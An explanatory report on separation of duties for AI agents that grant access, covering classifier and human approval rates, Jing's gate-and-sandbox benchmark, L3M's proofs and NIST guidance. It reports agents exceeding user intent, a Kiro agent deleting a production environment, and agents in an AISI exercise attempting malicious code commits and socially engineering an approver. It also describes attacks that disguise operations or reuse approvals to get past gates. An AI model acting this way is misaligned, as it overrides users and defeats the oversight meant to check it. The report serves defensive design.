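In Anthropic's tests, the classifier blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions but missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses, it detected the danger but treated a vague approval as permission for the specific action. This is worrying for access requests because all six of the purchasing firm's tickets came with a manager's approval.

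### How carefully do people approve requests?

The argument for an AI reviewer is strongest when the alternative is a person clicking through prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time, while an AI classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed level.

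In the same data, a hurried person added little to a good classifier. The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, so requiring both to approve would have raised the number blocked from 937 to 943 out of 1,053. Even a person and a model did not fail independently, because the testers did better on the commands that the classifier also caught, stopping 137 of 937.

Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers had no projects of their own at risk, so they may have been less careful than an administrator would be. But its usage data are consistent with the test results, since users approved 97% of permission prompts. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026), a survey of 21 proposed permission systems and five commercial agents, cites earlier research showing that people grant too much when prompts overwhelm them. The survey found that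 the commercial products often left users to choose between frequent prompts and AI reviewers that offer little transparency or control.

An AI reviewer can also catch a bad grant. When someone at Anthropic asked for read-only access to billing, Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control, and a classifier blocked it. That error was visible in a single request, but a toxic combination of permissions spread across several people's tickets would be harder to see.

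### Why one party should still be human

Even so, there is a good case for requiring a person to approve any grant that affects ordering or payment. An attacker who takes over the orchestrator can direct every agent below it, but not Dana. She can also phone the finance director to ask whether he really waived a rule, whereas an agent may have only the ticket. She may also make different mistakes than the agents do. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Agents might also cooperate to get around a check, and a person outside their chain of control could notice.

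Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, despite the results of its experiment. The recommendation is consistent with those results if people have few decisions to make. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval but only 3% of individual permission requests. Plans may have more in them to reject, but the difference suggests that people don't approve everything automatically. Tomašev and colleagues say it is crucial to establish how many agents one person can oversee without too much fatigue or error. Until someone measures this for access requests, a firm could start with a low limit and test its approvers with occasional bad requests, as Anthropic did.

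The purchasing firm could have an AI reviewer screen every ticket and send a person only the grants that involve the firm's four purchasing permissions. The AI reviewer would not count as a separate party if the same operator ran both it and the agent, but the person would, as long as she didn't direct the agent or benefit from the grant.

Independent reviewers can all miss a problem if none of them has the information needed to spot it. If Dana and two unrelated AI reviewers each saw only ticket 4, all three could reasonably approve it.

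## What happened when duties were separated in working agent systems?

An approval helps only if nothing can run without it and the action that runs is the one the approver saw. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, published in September 2026 by independent researcher Qishuai Jing, tests a system designed to guarantee both. The agents in the tests work with a computer's files and settings, not a company's roles.

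### Four roles and a single-use approval

Jing's system puts four roles between an agent and the operating system:

- A planner drafts the action.
- A policy gate allows the action, refuses it or asks a person.
- An executor checks the approval again and runs the action.
- An auditor reviews the log on a schedule and reports anything unresolved.

The system follows an arrangement in imperial China, where one department drafted orders, another reviewed them and a third carried them out. The gate is ordinary code with a file of 17 rules. If nobody answers a request for approval within a fixed time, the system refuses the request.

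An agent can submit an action as a command or as a "structured intent", a form with an operation from a fixed list, full file paths and a few typed details. With the form, the gate does not need to interpret command syntax. Access requests would suit this format well, since most need little more than a person, a role and an end date.

Each approval covers the exact bytes that will run. When the gate approves a file, it records a digest, a short fingerprint of the contents. The executor recalculates the digest just before running the file and stops if it has changed. Each approval also works only once, and the executor itself records that it has been used. If the purchasing firm had the same rule, an approval that let Carl join Finance in July could not be reused to put him back there in August.

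After tests showed that earlier versions needed both features, Jing made the system check the file again before running it and limited each approval to one use. The tests included 31 attempts to alter an approved action or misuse an approval. The second file check increased blocked attempts from 61.3% to 90.3% of the total. Single-use approvals raised the share of reuse attempts blocked from 77.8% to 100%.

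### What the attacks achieved

The benchmark has 313 cases: 54 ordinary tasks, 74 openly dangerous operations, 122 disguised ones, the 31 attacks on approvals, and 32 faults such as a missing policy file. Jing finalized the cases before testing and ran them against eight versions of the system. The attacker controls everything the agent submits but cannot change the gate, its rules or the log.

The main measure is the share of disguised operations that got through, counting only the 117 that could have run at all.

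| Version | Disguised operations that got through | Ordinary tasks wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 98.3% | 0% |
| Simple gate | 43.6% | 0% |
| Full architecture | 30.8% | 0% |
| Full architecture with the file check before running | 30.8% | 0% |
| The same with an operating-system sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |

A sandbox limits what a program can reach on the computer, regardless of what the gate has allowed. The final version stopped 106 attacks that the unprotected version did not. The simple gate accounted for 64 of these, the rest of the architecture for 15 and the sandbox for 27, so most of the benefit came from a basic check outside the model and from confinement, and less came from the more elaborate division of roles.

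The 7.7% is also partly an estimate, because it relies on a model of how the sandbox would behave. Jing ran 94 of the commands against the real sandbox, and 66 gave a usable result. Five of those, or 7.6%, had an effect. That is close to 7.7%, but the model had predicted 3.0% for the same 66 commands, and none of the five commands it expected to succeed was among the five that did. Better evidence comes from running 88 commands with the sandbox on and off. Turning it off let through 45 commands that it had stopped, and no command got through only when it was on.

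The final version allowed openly dangerous operations more often than disguised ones. The paper gives a "false allow" rate of 23.0%, which matches 17 of the 74 openly dangerous cases.

In all these figures, a request for human approval counts as a success for the attacker, as if the agent had approved its own request. This is a sensible worst case, but it means the tests measured a separation-of-duty system without its human approver. A careful approver would presumably have stopped some of the remaining attacks.

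The sandbox wrongly blocked six of the 54 ordinary tasks because its list of places where agents could write left out some that the gate's list included. The gate refused none of the 54. With so few tasks, the true rate of wrong refusals could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 22%, but a company could probably reduce it by making the two lists match.

### Telling a model to ask first

A simpler approach is to instruct the model to get approval before doing anything dangerous. Jing gave this instruction to Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek v4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Astra and had each judge 150 of the cases five times. Together they permitted 78.1% of the dangerous operations and 94.7% of the disguised ones.

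These percentages also count asking for approval as permitting the operation, even though the instruction required asking. GPT-6 Astra, for example, never refused outright but asked for confirmation in 32.7% of its calls. The 78.1% therefore shows how much would have gone ahead if nobody independent had answered the models' questions, not how often the models ignored the instruction.

The models were also inconsistent. Given the same case five times, at the setting meant to minimise randomness, they made the same decision every time in only 48.7% to 71.3% of cases. If an access-administration agent behaved like this, someone might get a refused request approved by submitting it again.

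The instruction interfered with ordinary tasks less often than the full system did. By majority decision, Claude Opus 5 failed to carry out one of 30 ordinary tasks and the other two models carried out all of them, while the full system wrongly refused six of 54. The samples differ, so this comparison is rough. The gate used no model tokens, while the models cost an average of $0.22 per decision.

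### Missing records

History-based separation of duty depends on a complete record of who did what. When two processes wrote to Jing's log at the same time, 9.66% of the records were lost, and with eight processes, 31.32% were lost. A file lock eliminated the loss but made each write take about 4.5 times as long.

If the purchasing firm lost the record of Bob's order, the payment software would not stop him from paying for it, despite the rule against paying for one's own order. Several copies of an agent working in parallel would create the same conditions as in the test.

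Old records were also slow to find. In a log of 50,000 entries, which a system making a few hundred decisions a day could reach in a month or two, finding the oldest entry took 676 milliseconds. A redesign cut this to 228 milliseconds and reduced the time to find a recent entry from 164 milliseconds to less than one. Payment checks often need older entries because orders can stay open for weeks, so the log needs an index.

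The benchmark revealed four software faults that a review of the design had missed. One made the system refuse every request of two kinds, which at first looked like stricter security. A firm that tests its agent only with bad requests could misread such a fault in the same way.

Jing built and tested the system alone, on one Windows computer, and excluded collusion between agents. The cases cover individual actions and their approvals, not permissions that build up over time. All six of the firm's tickets could pass such a gate, each with a valid single-use approval, unless one of the gate's rules ran the direct check against e1 and e2.

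### L3M and what its proofs cover

*L3M*, a system from a team at Amazon, lets agents pass permissions to the agents they create but never to themselves. Its security claims rely on mathematical proof. The system is written in Lean 4, a language for writing software and proving statements about it, with a computer checking every proof.

A person writes the first agent's grant. When that agent tries to create another, the harness, the software that carries out the model's requests, looks up the parent's grant in a ledger. If the request goes beyond the grant, the harness rejects it instead of reducing it to what the grant allows. At start-up, the harness also creates a token for each kind of access in an agent's grant, and no tool can use that access without the token. Hidden instructions in a document may change the model's requests, but they don't give it new tokens.

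| What the team proved | What the proof leaves out |
|---|---|
| No agent grants permissions to itself, and a new agent's grant stays within its parent's | Grants that a person changes later |
| Start-up creates tokens only for access in the grant | Forged tokens, which checks on the code are meant to prevent |
| One batch of budget loans to new agents cannot exceed the parent's budget | Later loans and repayments |
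| Under the default settings, any tool whose effects are irreversible and have no preset limit goes to review | Whether the reviewer makes the right decision |

The team also proved that a descendant agent can have more access than the first agent's written grant allows. A new agent also receives access to its parent's own work, which the parent's written grant doesn't list. The corrected version of the main theorem includes this extra access.

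The team argues that the separate guarantees work together over a whole session, but no theorem proves it. The rule against self-granting also depends on withholding a permission called "wild", which allows commands outside any sandbox. An agent with that permission could reach its own grant and the ledger, and the only safeguard would be a review of the command.

The proofs don't rule out toxic combinations. *L3M* states that the system "does not object" if a person gives one agent both private source code and unrestricted internet access. The theorem also compares each agent's grant only with the grants of agents above it, so it doesn't cover a combination split between two agents with the same parent.

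### Limiting what two agents can tell each other

*L3M* describes several optional ways to divide work. In one, a private agent can read a project's source code but has no internet access, while a researcher agent can search the internet but cannot read the code. They communicate only by messages, which limits how much of the code can leak.

Let S be the source code, M all the messages from the private agent, E everything the researcher sends out, and Z the public information available to both. If the messages have a fixed total length of k bytes, then:

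I(S; E | Z) ≤ I(S; M | Z) ≤ H(M | Z) ≤ 8k bits

Here I measures how much one thing reveals about another, and H measures how much information the messages contain. The researcher learns about the code only from the messages, so it cannot reveal more about the code than the messages do. A byte has eight bits, so k bytes can carry at most 8k bits. If the private agent sends 100 bytes in total, at most 800 bits about the code can leak, however many websites the researcher visits.

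The bound fails if the agents have any other way to communicate, such as the timing or number of their messages. L3M does not yet enforce a limit of this kind, so whoever sets up the agents has to ensure that the conditions hold.

Another arrangement protects an agent from instructions hidden in what it reads. A temporary agent with no permissions reads a bug report and answers one question with "yes", "no" or "unclear". Only that word reaches the agent that can act, so a malicious report can pass on at most log₂ 3 (about 1.58) bits.

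This would help with free-text tickets. At the purchasing firm, a temporary agent could read each ticket and return one of the five department names or "unclear". A deceptive ticket could still lead the agent to choose the wrong department, but a false claim that the finance director had waived a check would never reach the agent that makes grants. The firm would still need the direct check to refuse Carl's holiday-cover ticket, which really is a request for Finance.

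### What the restrictions cost

The Amazon team tested L3M on 37 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. Every version used Claude Opus 5 and had three attempts at each task. The team compared L3M with Anthropic's Claude Code with its permission checks turned off.

| System | Tasks solved within three attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Code without permission checks | 59.5% |
| L3M with a command shell and no review | 41.7% |
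| L3M with a shell and AI review, unresolved calls approved | 40.5% |
| L3M with a shell and AI review, unresolved calls rejected | 43.2% |
| L3M with only tools that are reversible or have preset limits | 27.0% |

The L3M team compares the second and last rows and says that the restricted tools achieve about two thirds of what the shell does. By number of successful attempts, the figure is just over half, with 18 for the restricted tools and 34 for the shell. The gap between L3M and Claude Code may have other causes, since the team had not yet tuned L3M for efficiency.

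A second model without any tools reviewed each shell command, and the agent could defend the command or choose another way to do the work. This review made no significant difference to the success rate, but it added about 85% more model calls and 50% more tokens. Only 2.4% of reviewed commands ended in a disagreement that would have gone to a person, so a human approver would have few decisions to make, though the test didn't measure whether those commands were the right ones to escalate. The test also included no attacks, so it doesn't show how much harm the restrictions prevent.

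No agent had the job of assigning roles under SoD policies in this test, Jing's test, Muruaga's tests of composition closure, or the coding-agent study in *AuthorityLens*. These studies therefore cannot show how often an access-administration agent would create a toxic combination, or how many legitimate grants a check would block.

### What official guidance requires

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has a general rule on separation of duty, control AC-5 in its catalogue of safeguards, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020). According to Open Security Architecture's *AC-05 Separation of Duties*, the control requires an organisation to identify and document the "duties of individuals requiring separation" and then define access that supports the separation.

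The control's discussion section in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5* says that violations can span several systems, so an organisation should consider all those systems together. An agent that manages roles in the purchasing system therefore also needs to know who can pay through a separate banking website. The section also says that the people who administer access should not administer audit functions. For an agent, this would mean it must not be able to edit or delete the log of its own grants.

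AC-5 uses the word "individuals" but doesn't specify whether an AI agent counts as one, or whether two agents under the same operator count as two. A company could assign ordering and payment to separate agent accounts and claim to comply, even if one orchestrator directed both.

NIST's newer work on agents has not yet filled this gap. In February 2026, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, asked for public comments on a planned project. They asked how to apply least privilege to an agent whose actions are hard to predict, how to link an agent's actions to a human's authorisation, and how to judge the sensitivity of data that an agent has combined from several sources. The last question resembles the problem of toxic combinations, but it concerns data instead of grants, and they never mention separation of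 duty. They do list NGAC, the standard whose safety Tan and colleagues analysed, among those the project might use.

*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the paper received more than 600 formal responses. NIST's *Back to the Future*, published in August, draws on those responses to warn against shared credentials, broad access and too many approval prompts. It recommends giving each agent its own identity, linked to the user or system that operates it. This would give a firm part of what it needs to count parties by who controls them, but the post doesn't discuss separation of duty either.

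NIST is also adapting its catalogue to AI through overlays, which select and adjust controls for particular uses. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* lists one overlay for single agents and another for systems of several agents. (The project's name changed in October 2026, after an executive order required US agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence".) As of 20 October, the project page offered only an outline for predictive AI. The overlay for several agents would be a natural place to define what counts as a separate party.

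Cloud providers give more specific advice. In July 2026, Microsoft recommended using different roles or tools for reading and writing when an agent both investigates a problem and fixes it, and requiring extra approval for changes to privileges. It also advised companies to analyse permissions in aggregate, because several "reasonable" roles can together allow a harmful chain of actions. That warning fits the firm's six tickets well, but the advice doesn't give a rule for which combinations to forbid or how many people a task should need.

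AWS concentrates on limiting each agent separately. Besides a cap on permissions, it recommends credentials that last 15 to 60 minutes and a quarterly review of access. It also warns against responding to an agent's access errors by granting more permissions without checking whether the agent should have them. An access-administration agent could easily make this mistake, since an access error is often the reason for the ticket. The guidance has no rule about combinations of permissions held by different parties, and a quarterly review could leave Alice and Bob with all four purchasing permissions for three months.

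### An interruption at AWS

An AWS incident in December 2025 shows why an agent's permissions and its approver both matter. The Standard's *Amazons cloud unit hit was hit by least two outages*, citing the Financial Times, reported a 13-hour interruption to a system customers used. Engineers had allowed Amazon's Kiro coding agent to make changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment".

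Amazon disputed this account. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, the company blamed user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", not AI. It said the interruption affected only AWS Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking spending, in one of its 39 regions.

According to an online repost of what appears to be the Financial Times article *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, employees said that AI tools had the same permissions as the engineers using them, and that the engineers in the December incident and another had not needed the usual approval from a second person. Amazon said that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that the engineer had broader permissions than expected.

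If the employees' account is right, Amazon's explanation and the criticism of its AI tools can both be correct. The engineer and the agent shared one set of permissions, so they were effectively one party. The missing second approval was therefore an access-control failure, whichever of them made the mistake. Requiring that approval would have given someone else a chance to question the deletion. Amazon has since added "numerous safeguards", according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*.

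### When an agent puts pressure on the approver

An agent can also target the person whose approval it needs. Bhushan (2026), in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, describes a cybersecurity exercise that the UK AI Security Institute ran 122 times with several models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet without escaping their sandbox. These actions included an attempt to add malicious code to a public software project and a social engineering campaign to get a maintainer's approval.

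Bhushan mainly recommends narrowing an agent's authority each time it delegates a task, but this would not protect an approver from manipulation. At the purchasing firm, Dana should be able to see the result of the direct check without relying on the agent's description, and to contact the requester's manager through a channel the agent doesn't control.
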